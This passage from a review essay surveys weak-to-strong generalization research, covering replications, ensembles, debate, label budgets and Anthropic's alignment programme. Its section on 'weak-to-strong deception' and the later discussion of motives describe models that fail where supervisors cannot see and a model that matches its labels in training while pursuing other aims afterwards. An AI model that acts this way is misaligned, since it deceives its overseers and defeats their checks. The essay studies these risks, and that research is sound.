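| Training method | TruthfulQA content | TruthfulQA style | AlpacaEval content | AlpacaEval style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
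| Rewritten labels | 7.33 | 7.99 | 8.08 | 6.71 |
| Bootstrapping through GPT-3.5-Turbo | 3.79 | 8.42 | 6.14 | 8.65 |
| Stand-in for the confidence loss | 7.92 | 2.38 | 8.58 | 2.42 |

Bootstrapping taught the model the pirate style but made its answers less accurate, while the stand-in for OpenAI's confidence loss preserved accuracy but did not teach the style. Rewriting the labels preserved accuracy nearly as well as the stand-in and kept most of the style. The comparison with OpenAI's method is only approximate. Outsiders could not train OpenAI's models with a custom loss, so the researchers mixed the strong model's own answers into the training data instead. Pirate talk is also an unusually convenient task, because style and factual accuracy are largely unrelated.

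Mathematics is a more realistic test. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5-Turbo on a weaker model's solutions often made it worse than before, while fine-tuning it on rewritten solutions improved it. GPT-4o-mini gained little even from rewritten solutions. Somerstep and colleagues argue that a result counts as weak-to-strong generalization only if the student also outperforms the strong model as it was before fine-tuning. By that standard, some of the 2023 chess results would be failures.

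Much of the same group returned to the method in 2025 with *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*. According to Yao and colleagues' summary, biased weak examples can elicit the right behaviour only if the strong model acquired it in pretraining. Refinement therefore offers little help with a skill or value that the strong model has never learned.

### Gains without pretraining

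These theories mostly assume that pretraining has given the student good representations. Several papers from 2025 show that weak-to-strong generalization can happen without pretraining, at least in simple models.

Medvedev and colleagues proved this for random-feature networks, in which the hidden layer keeps its random starting weights and only the output layer learns. According to Yao and colleagues, the student's advantage here comes from early stopping combined with its larger capacity, which lets it represent parts of the true function that the supervisor cannot. Training tends to fit the strongest patterns first, so a student that stops in time can learn the task before it fits much of the supervisor's error. This offers a mathematical explanation for why stopping early helped in 2023, though the networks studied are far simpler than GPT-4. Related papers reach similar conclusions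 for small convolutional networks and for students whose training settings compensate for a supervisor's poor ones.

*Discrepancies are Virtue*, by Dong and colleagues, connects weak-to-strong generalization to intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions a model needs to adapt to a task. A model may have billions of weights and still need to adjust only a few combinations of them. Their theorem bounds the student's error in terms of the intrinsic dimension, and a lower dimension gives a tighter bound. Pretraining tends to lower the intrinsic dimension, so it has a role in this explanation too.

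### Pretraining as a starting point

Yao and colleagues argue that weak-to-strong generalization in language models requires pretraining, even if simpler models may not need it. In their theoretical model, the correct answer depends on one direction in a d-dimensional space. Pretraining finds the direction along which the data vary most. The closer this is to the direction that determines the answer, the better the student's starting point.

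In d dimensions, a random starting point typically has a correlation of only about 1/√d with the right direction, which is 0.01 when d is 10,000. The researchers adapt an earlier theorem to show that, for a suitably difficult target and a number of examples proportional to d, a model starting there learns essentially nothing even from correct labels. A weak supervisor with some knowledge of the task therefore outperforms the strong model trained on correct labels, known as the strong ceiling.

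Their own theorem applies to a student that starts close enough to the truth. It assumes a detectable pattern in the pretraining data, a task aligned with that pattern, a supervisor whose bias is not too large, and small training steps. Under these conditions, the student stays in the favourable region, and the upper bound on its distance from the truth falls towards a floor set by training noise and the supervisor's bias. The part of that floor due to bias is proportional to the square of the bias.

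For three example networks, the proof guarantees a favourable region of only 0.6 to 6.1 degrees around the truth, while simulations found one of up to about 50 degrees. The theorem also limits the student's distance from the truth without comparing it directly with the supervisor's. If the supervisor is good enough to be inside the same region, the bound alone does not show that the student beats it. In the simulations, well-initialised students overtook their supervisor but drifted back towards its level if training went on too long.

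In their experiment on real models, Yao and colleagues used 154 saved versions of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, taken from successive stages of pretraining, as students. Models from the same families with about a billion parameters supplied the labels. The tasks were to predict which answers people or an AI had judged more helpful or more harmless. The earliest students, including about the first 15 versions of Pythia, failed to beat their supervisor. With more pretraining, performance rose and then levelled off with a good deal of fluctuation.

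This confirms that a student needs adequate pretraining, but part of the finding is nearly true by definition, because a seven-billion-parameter model at the start of pretraining is large but not strong, and it would probably do badly with correct labels too. The levelling off is more informative because it suggests that further pretraining of the same model does not steadily reduce the effect of a weak supervisor.

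The researchers also tried to predict the students' success by measuring how accurately a linear probe could read the relevant concept from each pretrained version. For Pythia on the harmlessness task, this accuracy explained about 90% of the variation in the students' performance, and it was a better predictor than pretraining loss. However, the students were themselves linear layers on top of frozen models, so the probe measured something very similar to what they had to learn. It might not predict the results of full fine-tuning as well.

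### Feature elicitation and forgetting

Awano and Suzuki ask how training on a weak model's outputs could bring out knowledge that a strong model already has in a vague form. Most earlier theories treat the strong model's internal features as fixed, but Awano and Suzuki analyze a two-layer network whose features change over many training steps.

The true reward is a sum of parts, one for each task, and each part depends on a single direction in the data. Pretraining has narrowed the strong model's search for each direction from d dimensions to a smaller number, s. The supervisor is a small network that has learned one of the tasks well. The strong model generates examples relevant to that task, the supervisor scores them, and the strong model trains on a transformed version of the scores.

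The main theorem is that a constant fraction of the strong model's neurons for this task will align with the right direction after about s^(3/2) steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. The number of steps depends on s, not on the much larger d. A second result is that the features for other tasks survive if those tasks occupy more neurons than the new one or matter less to the reward.

A third theorem compares this with standard supervised fine-tuning on accurate scores, which can make the model forget an old task. If that task's direction resembles the new one, its neurons can turn towards the new direction before the intended neurons have learned it.

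A simulation with two tasks and 1,024 dimensions, 128 of them relevant, agreed with the theory. After 10,000 steps of weak-to-strong training, the neurons suited to the new task had an alignment of about 0.95 with the right direction, and the other task's neurons had hardly moved. Under standard fine-tuning, the new task's neurons had not settled after 20 million steps, and the other task's neurons had turned towards the new direction, with an alignment of about 0.8.

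The result doesn't mean that weak labels are better than correct ones, because the two methods also use different inputs and transform the scores differently. Weak-to-strong training benefits from examples that the strong model chooses, whereas the standard method draws its examples from the whole space. A fairer test of the labels would give both methods the same inputs.

The theorem also defines success more loosely than most of this research. The accuracy it guarantees on the new task can't exceed a limit that depends partly on the supervisor's errors. The student surpasses its specialised supervisor by keeping other abilities the supervisor never had, rather than by correcting the supervisor's mistakes. Keeping those abilities would still be valuable in practice, since an aligned model that has forgotten how to program would be of little use.

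Awano and Suzuki relate their theory to the 2023 finding that extra training on the text of a task improves reward modelling. Such training might make the strong model's examples more relevant to the task, which would improve what it learns. It might also shift neurons for other tasks towards the new one and cause more forgetting. All their experiments use artificial data and a supervisor made by adding noise to the true function. They do not analyse the network's second layer, so they leave open whether the preserved features would still produce good rewards.

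### What the theories explain about the 2023 results

The table compares these theories with the questions that Burns and colleagues left open.

| Question from 2023 | Best available answer | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Why does the student not copy every mistake? | It cannot represent some mistakes, or copying them would contradict correct labels nearby | Large models can probably represent most mistakes |
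| How does the kind of mistake matter? | Scattered mistakes are easier to correct than clustered ones | Nobody can map human mistakes on tasks that people cannot judge |
| What makes a concept easy to elicit? | It is already among the model's concepts, and a linear probe can read it | Measuring this takes correct labels |
| Why does early stopping help? | The student learns the task before it learns the supervisor's errors | The best moment to stop is still unknown without correct labels |
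| Can anyone estimate the student's error without correct labels? | The misfit estimates the improvement under strict assumptions | The student's remaining error is still unknown |
| Why is reward modelling so much harder than the language tasks? | None of these theories gives a specific answer | A theory would have to treat both kinds of task together |

Some of these answers differ partly in emphasis. Misfit arises when the student cannot represent a supervisor's mistake, and also when it could represent the mistake but could copy it only by contradicting its other labels. Both theories therefore explain why the student would depart from its supervisor. They differ in what a researcher would have to measure, and the neighbourhood account seems more realistic for a large model because it doesn't require the student to be incapable of copying the mistake.

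To predict PGR, a theory would need the errors of the supervisor, the ceiling and the student before anyone trained the student. The misfit can be measured only after training, and on the solubility data it implied impossible errors. The bounds of Lang and colleagues also require the trained student's error on the weak labels. Probe accuracy can be measured beforehand, but Yao and colleagues found its relationship to performance in students that had already been trained, and the 90% figure comes from one model family on one task. They could test the relationship with fairly little compute by fitting it on Pythia and publishing predictions for OLMo's three accuracies before training the models.

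## Replications, new methods and tests of the analogy outside the large labs

Researchers outside the large labs soon reproduced the basic effect reported in 2023 with open models. In most of their experiments, a larger model trained on a smaller model's labels outperformed the smaller model. Improving on plain fine-tuning was much harder. The clearest gains came from giving the student better labels, which is useful but doesn't solve the problem of learning more from bad labels.

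### EleutherAI's replication

In 2024 EleutherAI repeated the three steps with Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student. It used the language datasets from the 2023 paper, with SciQ (a set of science questions) in two versions, and added two more datasets, for a total of 25. There was no gap to close on four of them, and the student beat its supervisor on each of the other 21.

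The researchers then tried many possible improvements, including having the student correct its own training labels. A student that labels better than its supervisor can relabel the training questions, and a fresh copy of the large model can learn from the new labels. Even a copy that imitated those labels perfectly should do no worse than the first student. Two rounds of relabeling did not consistently improve the results.

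They also tested the confidence loss from 2023 and two variations on it. One leaves the student's prediction as a probability instead of rounding it, which in effect penalizes the student for being unsure. The other skips every question on which the student is already confident. None of the three was convincingly better than plain cross-entropy.

The remaining attempts used probes on the activations halfway through the pretrained model. The researchers tried the probes as classifiers, as a filter that dropped the 10% of weak labels the probes disagreed with most, and as a source of new labels for the student. All three did poorly compared with ordinary weak-to-strong training. A probe beat the student on some datasets, but without correct labels nobody could tell in advance which ones.

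The confidence loss came closest to working. It did better than plain cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets. If each method were equally likely to win on each dataset, 16 or more wins would happen only about 1.3% of the time. But two other tests EleutherAI ran, which account for the size of each win and loss, gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079, so the few losses must have been fairly large. EleutherAI also tested enough ideas that one was likely to look good by luck.

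EleutherAI suggests that plain training may already draw out nearly all of the strong model's knowledge about these tasks. That would explain the negative results, but so could model size. In OpenAI's results, the confidence loss made little difference with students about the size of EleutherAI's models and became much more effective with larger ones. This size comparison is rough because EleutherAI placed its models on OpenAI's curves by assuming that GPT-4 has about two trillion parameters.

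### Better labels from several supervisors

If it is hard to get more out of weak labels, researchers can try to improve the labels instead. Sang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried this on SciQ with GPT-2 models in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning*.

They first combined several weak supervisors by bagging, a standard technique in which each model trains on a different random sample of the data and the models then vote. Voting cancels mistakes that only a few of the models make, but not mistakes that they all share.

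Seventeen copies of GPT-2 small together reached 68.9% accuracy, compared with 66.1% for a single copy. How much a student gained depended on the student's size. GPT-2 large improved from 67.6% to 68.8%, but GPT-2 XL, the largest student, stayed at 68.2%. Seven copies of GPT-2 medium did somewhat better as supervisors, raising GPT-2 XL from 73.0% to 73.8%.

A more accurate supervisor did not always produce a better student. When Sang and colleagues combined classifiers from 13 different layers of GPT-2 medium, the supervisor reached 71.9%, slightly above the 71.4% from bagging, but the student, GPT-2 XL, reached only 73.1%. They suggest that bagging kept more variety among the supervisors. The differences are too small to prove this, but it fits the earlier finding that the kind of mistake matters as well as the number.

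Boosting, in which each new model concentrates on the examples its predecessors got wrong, didn't help. One version raised the supervisor's accuracy from 68.5% to 69.5% but lowered GPT-2 XL's from 68.5% to 67.9%. The later models trained mostly on unusual cases, and some did little better than guessing.

### Background knowledge and debate

Sang and colleagues also had the strong model help its own supervisor, as in scalable oversight. The supervisor was a 1.8-billion-parameter chat model that had not been trained on the task. The helper and the student were both versions of a seven-billion-parameter model. In one arrangement, the helper wrote background knowledge about each question before the supervisor labelled it. In the other, two copies of the helper debated whether the proposed answer was right.

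| Help for the supervisor | Supervisor accuracy | Student accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.6 | 82.6 |
| Background knowledge | 74.9 | 84.8 |
| Background knowledge, 11 runs combined | 76.8 | 85.1 |
| Debate, one round | 64.2 | 81.9 |
| Debate, three rounds | 66.7 | 82.2 |

Background knowledge raised the supervisor's accuracy by 7.3 points but the student's by only 2.2. With about 2,000 test examples, the sampling error on each student score is around 0.8 points, so the 2.2-point gain is probably real. The further 0.3 points from combining 11 runs could easily be chance.

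The smaller gain for the student also shows how PGR can mislead when a method changes the supervisor. If the strong ceiling on this task were 90%, PGR without background knowledge would be 15.0/22.4, or 0.67. With background knowledge, it would be 0.77 measured from the unaided supervisor, but 0.66 measured from the supervisor that produced the labels. By the second measure, the labels improved but the student generalized from them no better than before.

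Debate made the supervisor worse. In one example, the small model had to judge whether "hydrogen" answered a question about what organic chemistry studies. It correctly rejected the answer when it saw the question alone, but accepted it after reading arguments from both sides. Sang and colleagues think the context was too long for a model of this size, and that debate may be poorly suited to factual questions.

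Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, got a better result with a stronger supervisor that they trained to use the debates. (Hao Lang of Alibaba is not the Lang behind the theory of expansion.) Their method has three steps:

1. Two copies of the strong model, Qwen-14B, argue for opposite answers over three turns. A random draw decides which copy defends which answer.
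2. Four copies of the weak model, Qwen-7B, train on correct labels with a debate transcript attached to each question. Each copy sees a different debate.
3. The four supervisors label new questions, and the strong model trains on the average of their predictions.

The table gives accuracy on the four tasks, with plain weak-to-strong training for comparison.

| Task | Weak supervisor | Plain student | Student, one supervisor with debate | Student, four supervisors with debates | Ceiling |
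|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 90.0 | 91.5 | 91.7 | 92.6 | 93.4 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 86.0 | 88.0 | 88.2 | 88.7 | 89.9 |
| CosmosQA (common sense) | 87.5 | 88.2 | 88.4 | 88.8 | 89.8 |
| Anthropic-HH (preferences) | 48.8 | 49.5 | 49.5 | 50.2 | 50.8 |

Accuracy rose by only 1.1 points on SciQ and 0.7 points on Anthropic-HH. Performance gap recovered (PGR) rose much more, from 44% to 76% on SciQ and from 35% to 70% on Anthropic-HH, because the gap between supervisor and ceiling was never more than four points. The Anthropic-HH result means very little, because guessing would score 50% and even the ceiling model barely reached that.

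Most of the gain came from having several supervisors. A single supervisor with debate transcripts improved the student by at most 0.2 points over plain training, while going from one supervisor to four added 0.4 to 0.9. Debate still played a part, because four supervisors that shared one transcript did hardly better than one, but the variety between debates seems to have mattered more than debate itself. Lang, Huang and Li do not test an ensemble without transcripts, which would be the natural check because Sang and colleagues had already improved some students by bagging alone.

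They also measure PGR from the original supervisor, which had no debates to read, so a higher PGR could come entirely from better labels, as in the SciQ example with the assumed ceiling. This matters for the scientific question of how far a student can go beyond its supervisor, though it hardly matters to anyone who wants a better-aligned model.

Later work suggests why debate failed in one study and helped in the other. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a follow-up using code, logic and mathematics questions, reports that debate beats consultancy only when the judge is above a capability threshold. For instance, debate helped when Gemini 3 Flash judged Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when Qwen3-4B judged a much larger Qwen model. The judges that failed tended to summarise the arguments instead of checking them, and made elementary arithmetic mistakes when they did check. A model with 1.8 billion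 parameters from the start of 2024 was probably well below the threshold.

Longer debates have produced mixed results. Lang, Huang and Li found that accuracy fell after three turns because their debaters could not handle long transcripts. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used a judge's verdicts to train a strong model and found that an extra turn helped only when the researchers switched off the judge's written reasoning and limited its reply to 50 words. A judge restricted in this way may still be a fairly capable model, so the result doesn't contradict the threshold.

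A judge's accuracy in a debate also depends on which side argues better. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Research Superalignment Should Advance Now with Alternating Competence and Conformity Optimization*, had GPT-4 Turbo judge debates between one honest and one dishonest model. With GPT-4 Turbo on both sides, the judge was right 62.2% of the time. This fell to 60.3% when the stronger GPT-4o took the dishonest side and rose to 67.5% when it took the honest side. The honest side seems to have the advantage, at least between these models, but a supervisor can't choose which side argues better.

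### Written solutions in mathematics

The methods described so far all deal with yes-or-no labels. Mathematics is a harder case because the student learns from whole written solutions. Guo and Yang's results on school mathematics included a student that did worse than its supervisor. Somerstep and colleagues often made GPT-3.5 worse by training it on a weaker model's solutions.

*The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (2024) points to one reason, which is that an error in a written solution can affect a single token, a passage or the whole response, whereas a classification label is either right or wrong. If a supervisor gets each step right 90% of the time, a ten-step solution is free of mistakes only about 35% of the time. The student then trains on many mostly good solutions with no indication of where they go wrong.

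Discarding doubtful solutions is the obvious remedy, but it skews the student's training towards easy problems, and a strong student can best show its ability on hard ones. If a supervisor solves 80% of the easy problems and 10% of the hard ones, even a perfect filter applied to an equal mix would leave eight easy problems for every hard one.

*Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* had the strong model select and refine its own training data. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) developed another two-stage method and tested it on two mathematics benchmarks. They report a PGR of up to 100% on some models.

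That is the best result in this line of work, but it is the highest from several models, and its importance depends on how wide the gap was. Training on self-selected data could also benefit from the shortcut in Wen and colleagues' mathematics test, where the most frequent answer was often correct. This would improve accuracy on such problems, but the improvement wouldn't carry over to tasks where the strong model's most common answer is wrong.

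In a later comparison, two researchers at Anthropic spent seven days refining four of the most promising published methods on a pair of open models and recovered 23% of the performance gap.

### A few good labels or many poor ones

Weak-to-strong experiments usually give the student no ground-truth labels, but in practice a developer might be able to afford some. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) asked how to divide a fixed budget between a few good labels and many bad ones. Both worked at EleutherAI, and they list OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants among their funders.

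Their main method trains the strong model, Llama 3 8B, first on weak labels from Qwen1.5 0.5B and then on correct labels for different questions. The main comparison assumes notional prices of $1 for a correct label and $0.10 for a weak one, but a real expert's label could cost far more.

| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that are weak |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | All |
| $65 | 70% | All |
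| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | None |

When the budget is very small, weak labels are the best buy, because the few correct labels it would cover can't teach the model the task. When the budget is large, it is best to buy only correct labels. In between, a mixture works best. The weak labels teach the model roughly what the task is, and once they stop helping, the correct labels improve it further. At $257, a mixture with 90% weak labels has about 1,200 weak labels and 135 correct ones, with roughly half the money spent on each kind.

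Adding two example questions to the prompt raised accuracy from 70% to 75% at a budget of $65. Using the good labels on the questions about which the half-trained model was least certain raised accuracy from 77% to 79% at $257, though the experts would have to wait for the first stage of training to finish before labeling. The confidence loss did not beat the basic method at any of these budgets, which is consistent with EleutherAI's result for models of this size.

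The weak labels would cost more in practice if a model had to supply them. Qwen1.5 0.5B learned each task from 8,000 correct labels, which would have cost about twice the largest budget in the table. Leaving out that cost is reasonable because the small model stands in for a hurried or inexpert human who needs no such training, but it means the table doesn't show that building a weak supervisor would save money.

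The results on larger models challenge weak-to-strong training as a method. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, between 256 and 1,024 correct labels did not reliably draw out Llama 3 8B's knowledge, but drew out most of Llama 3 70B's. GPT-4o mini reached 92% with about ten. If stronger models need fewer good labels, a small amount of careful expert labeling might be more useful than any method of using bad labels. Mallen and Belrose call this weak evidence. GPT-4o mini had already received extensive training as an assistant, which may have made exam questions unusually easy for it.

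The best defense of weak-to-strong research is its original motivation, that some tasks have no good labels at any price. But for many of the tasks that worry people, correct labels are probably just expensive. In Mallen and Belrose's example of finding subtle security holes in AI-written code, a team of specialists could eventually determine whether some programs contain them. For tasks like that, it would be odd to give the student no correct labels.

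### Students that fail where the supervisor cannot tell

Even if a student model's average accuracy improves, the model might behave well on everything its supervisor understands and badly on the rest. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) call this weak-to-strong deception and try to measure it in *Super(ficial)-alignment*.

In their experiments, a weak model teaches a strong one to prefer harmless replies while the strong model is also trained towards a conflicting goal. In the "explicit" version, the strong model receives an additional reward for leaning towards the harmful reply. In the more realistic "implicit" version, it also trains on 4,000 examples of helpfulness, a goal that sometimes conflicts with harmlessness. The main experiments used models ranging from GPT-2 to Mistral-7B, and additional ones used Llama 3 models of up to 70 billion parameters.

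The measurement works as follows:

1. Train one student on the weak labels alone and another with the conflicting goal added.
2. Collect the test questions that the first student gets right and the second gets wrong. These are the price of the conflict.
3. Count how many fall where the strong model knows the answer and the weak one doesn't. A model "knows" an answer if, after training on correct labels, it gives that answer a probability of at least 0.75.
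4. Divide this count by the total from step 2. The result is the deception score.

If the conflict makes the student lose 200 correct answers and 70 of them are in the supervisor's blind spot, the score is 70/200, or 0.35. Yang and colleagues argue that a well-behaved student should lose the blind-spot answers last, because it can answer those questions correctly and the supervisor can't detect its errors on them.

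In reward modelling, the scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5 when the smallest GPT-2 model was the supervisor. They rose as the student became stronger and fell as the supervisor became stronger. The pattern was similar when the labels showed only which reply the supervisor preferred, not how confident it was. Training only on labels that were both correct and confident did not help. Placing an intermediate model between the supervisor and the student lowered the scores by a limited amount.

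Part of this increase would occur by chance, because a stronger student knows more that its supervisor doesn't. The blind spot therefore covers more of the test, and a larger share of any errors falls in it. Yang and colleagues checked this with GPT-2 XL as the supervisor and found that the score grew faster than the blind spot, especially in the explicit version. They conclude that stronger models are themselves more inclined to deceive.

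A simpler explanation is that the student goes against the supervisor where the supervisor is least confident. In the explicit version of the reward-modelling test, a student that leans towards the harmful reply is trained on two loss terms. One pulls its prediction towards the weak label y, the probability the supervisor gives the harmless reply, and the other, with half the weight, pulls it towards 0. The combined loss is lowest at y/1.5. If y is 0.95, the minimum is at 0.63, so the student moves back to the harmless side. If y is 0.6, the minimum is at 0.4, and the student stays on the harmful side.

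The dividing line is y = 0.75, which happens to be the threshold for what the supervisor "knows". The reward therefore pushes errors towards the supervisor's blind spot whether or not the student represents what its supervisor can see. This calculation doesn't cover the implicit version or the experiments without confidence levels. But labels in the blind spot are also wrong more often, so they would protect the right behaviour less well in those experiments too. Keeping only confident labels removes the blind spot from the training data, which may be why it didn't help.

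"Deception" is therefore too strong a word for what the experiment measured. Students that had no conflicting goal also failed disproportionately in the blind spot, and Yang and colleagues similarly concede that they can't separate deception from the effect of wrong labels in this case.

Even if this objection is right about the cause, pressure from another goal still led students to fail where their supervisors could not have noticed, and a wider gap made this worse. A developer who checked such a model only on questions that people can judge would get a falsely reassuring result.

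### Harder questions and human supervisors

Another test of the analogy is whether training on easy questions carries over to harder ones. In 2023 it carried over less well in chess than in language. Agrawal, Ding and colleagues studied the same kind of shift with several weak models supervising together. On questions of the same difficulty as the training data, their method improved the supervisors by 4% and the student by 3.2%. When the difficulty changed, the supervisors improved by up to 6% but the student by at most 2.28%.

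This resembles the background-knowledge experiment, in which most of the supervisor's gain did not carry over to the student. The figures are maxima and may come from different datasets, so the comparison is loose. Questions can also change in ways other than difficulty. A model that learned honesty from short answers to factual questions might have to apply it to a month of autonomous work, a much greater change than moving from easy exam questions to hard ones. Yao and colleagues list several theoretical papers on distribution shift, but these cover only simplified Gaussian data.

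In all of the experiments described so far, the weak supervisor was a model. Research on scalable oversight also uses people, in a design called sandwiching, where non-experts supervise a model that knows more than they do and experts check the outcome. Lang, Huang and Li cite evidence from 2022 that people working with an AI assistant answered questions more accurately than people working alone. That evidence concerns the quality of the labels and does not show what a strong model would learn from the remaining mistakes.

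A simple, direct test of the analogy would be to have non-experts label difficult questions, train a strong base model on their labels, and compare it with a copy trained on equally accurate labels from a small model. If the model trained on human labels recovered much less of the performance gap, the model-to-model experiments would be too optimistic. There is some reason to expect this if human mistakes are easier to imitate than a small model's, as the 2023 paper warned.

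### Is this just learning from noisy labels?

A sceptic might say that weak-to-strong generalization is a new name for an old effect and offers little reassurance about superhuman AI. Suppose 100 nearly identical questions have labels that are right 60% of the time, with errors at random. A model that gives all of them the same answer will settle on the majority label, which is correct about 97% of the time. The student beats its supervisor by averaging, without any hidden knowledge. *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* notes that machine learning researchers have studied this problem extensively.

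Theoretical papers that produce the effect in simple networks without any pretraining give the objection some support. But averaging removes only errors that are more or less random, and student models in 2023 corrected those far better than systematic ones. When a student outperforms a supervisor with consistent misconceptions, something other than averaging must explain the gain, most likely what the student already knows.

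Yao and colleagues found that students beat their supervisor only after enough pretraining. This is further evidence that students draw on knowledge from pretraining, since averaging alone would not obviously produce that pattern. It isn't decisive, because a model that can hardly process text may also be unable to average over similar questions. The effect probably combines noise reduction with knowledge from pretraining, in proportions that differ between tasks.

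A more serious version of the objection concerns motives. In the usual experiment, the student doesn't see who is supervising it, doesn't try to persuade anyone, and has nothing to gain from a wrong answer. A superhuman model might differ in all of these respects. It could match its supervisors' labels perfectly during training and act on other aims later. PGR wouldn't reveal this, because it depends on questions that the experimenters can grade.

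Burns and colleagues had anticipated some of this criticism. They answered that the setup captures some, but not all, of the key difficulties of aligning superhuman models and lets researchers start making measurable progress now. That left later work to address the disanalogies and test the assumption that the base model has no prior reason to deceive its trainers.

This defence justifies using the experiments to learn how models generalize from honest mistakes, but it doesn't justify treating a high PGR as evidence that a model is trustworthy. The debate experiments and Yang and colleagues' experiments with conflicting goals come a little closer to the harder problem, but in both cases the researchers supplied the bad incentive. A model that had developed its own reasons to mislead people might be much better at hiding them.

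### How far these experiments could reach

The weak and strong models used outside OpenAI were closer in ability than those in the 2023 paper. The table compares their pretraining compute using EleutherAI's rule of thumb that compute grows with the square of the parameter count. The ratios are only rough because different model families train on very different amounts of text.

| Study | Widest pair with known sizes | Ratio of parameters | Rough ratio of compute | Tasks |
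|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | Smallest GPT-4-family model, GPT-4 | Undisclosed | 10,000,000 | 22 language datasets, chess, ChatGPT preferences |
| Yang and colleagues, main experiments | GPT-2 base, Mistral-7B | 56 | 3,000 | Harmlessness preferences |
| EleutherAI | Qwen1.5 0.5B, Llama 3 8B | 16 | 250 | 25 language datasets |
| Mallen and Belrose, main experiments | Qwen1.5 0.5B, Llama 3 8B | 16 | 250 | Seven language datasets |
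| Sang and colleagues | GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL | 12 | 150 | One language dataset |
| Yao and colleagues | About 1B, about 7B | 7 | 50 | Two preference tasks |
| Lang, Huang and Li | Qwen-7B, Qwen-14B | 2 | 4 | Four language datasets |

By the same rule, a ratio of ten million would require a student with about 3,200 times as many parameters as its supervisor. A supervisor with 0.5 billion parameters would need a student with about 1.6 trillion. A student with eight billion would need a supervisor with 2.5 million, which would probably be too weak to learn most of these tasks.

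The amount of data was a smaller obstacle. Lang, Huang and Li used up to 20,000 examples per task, and Yang and colleagues used 12,000 harmlessness examples in all. OpenAI used far more in chess, with 100,000 puzzles for a supervisor and its student, but language experiments of this kind don't need much more than the outside groups had. The type of data was a bigger problem, because outsiders did not have the preference comparisons used to train ChatGPT, on which the 2023 methods had done worst. Public preference data is an imperfect substitute, as the near-chance scores on Anthropic-HH show.

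Outside researchers couldn't independently check several of the 2023 results because they lacked access to frontier base models. The confidence loss helped most with the largest students, so its failure in small open models neither confirms nor refutes OpenAI's claim. Nor could they establish whether reward modelling remains as difficult at GPT-4's scale, or whether the largest students are less likely to copy their supervisors' errors.

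When Mallen and Belrose fine-tuned GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's paid service, they could not stop training early or add a new output layer, and they had to start from a model already trained as an assistant rather than a base model. They changed their Llama experiments to match these restrictions, but still could not tell whether GPT-4o mini needed so few labels because of its size, its earlier training or features of the service.

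Open models have since grown. *When does debate help a weak judge?* used two with around 120 billion parameters, Qwen3.5-122B and gpt-oss-120B, though as debaters rather than students. Pairing a student of that size with a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor would give a compute ratio of nearly 60,000 by the same rule. That is still well short of OpenAI's range, but it covers the four orders of magnitude that Burns and colleagues gave as the largest gap their plan would need to bridge. An outside group with enough computing power could now test the confidence loss across a gap of that size.

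## Anthropic takes up the problem, 2024 to 2025

Leike brought weak-to-strong generalization research to Anthropic in May 2024, but it remained a small part of his team's published work. In the team's main 2025 result on the subject, a model labelled its own training data, without a weak supervisor, and did about as well on several benchmarks as it did with correct labels. In early 2026, follow-up studies found that much simpler methods nearly matched these results, and that methods of this kind are unreliable on less convenient data.

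### Leike's programme and its place at Anthropic

Leike announced on 28 May 2024 that he was joining Anthropic, according to PYMNTS's *Former OpenAI Safety Head Jan Leike Joins Anthropic*. In his post, quoted in Fortune (2024), he said he was joining to "continue the superalignment mission". His new team's three research topics, including weak-to-strong generalization, were all familiar from OpenAI. He had discussed the plan for a trustworthy automated alignment researcher at length in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview recorded soon after the Superalignment team launched.

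Data Phoenix's *Jan Leike joined Anthropic as an alignment team lead* cites a report that Leike would answer to Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, and would manage the company's existing scalable oversight researchers.

By March 2025, Leike described himself on his website as co-leader of Anthropic's Alignment Science team. The team aimed to align an automated alignment researcher through weak-to-strong generalization, scalable oversight, and robustness to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training).

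*Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (January 2025) is the closest thing Anthropic has published to a ranking of the team's aims. It collects open problems that team members thought important and was not intended to be complete. An outside summary of it lists weak-to-strong generalization as one of several approaches to scalable oversight. Anthropic used "scalable oversight" in the same broad sense in 2026, for the whole problem of aligning models smarter than people, whereas Leike in 2023 had treated scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalization as separate methods to combine.

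Weak supervision was clearly not the main subject of the team's output. Anthropic lists 64 entries on its Alignment Science Blog from June 2024 to July 2026. Three are mainly about training a model when nobody can label its work reliably, and only one of those appeared before 2026. Far more deal with catching deception or sabotage, auditing models for hidden goals, and monitoring. The count is rough because some entries are announcements and the blog omits some related work.

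### Looking for labels that fit together

The only entry from 2025 is *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, by Wen, Ankner and colleagues. Two of its 13 authors, Burns and Leike, also co-wrote the 2023 paper. In the acknowledgements, Wen, Ankner and colleagues thank John Schulman, Leike's successor at OpenAI.

Instead of correcting for bad labels, Wen and colleagues have the model produce its own. Their algorithm, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels that make sense together. It takes a base model and a collection of unlabelled examples, such as proposed solutions to mathematics problems, and gives each possible set of labels D a score:

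U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

P(D) is mutual predictability, or how well the model can guess each label from all the others. For each example, the algorithm puts all the other examples and their labels into the prompt and records the probability the model gives to the remaining label. It then adds up the logarithms of these probabilities. I(D) counts contradictions, which are defined by simple rules. For instance, two solutions to the same problem cannot both be true if their final answers differ, and response A cannot be both better and worse than response B. The coefficient α sets the balance between the two terms.

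Labels are easy to predict from one another when they follow a rule the model recognises. Marking everything true is one such rule, so the score also needs to penalise contradictions.

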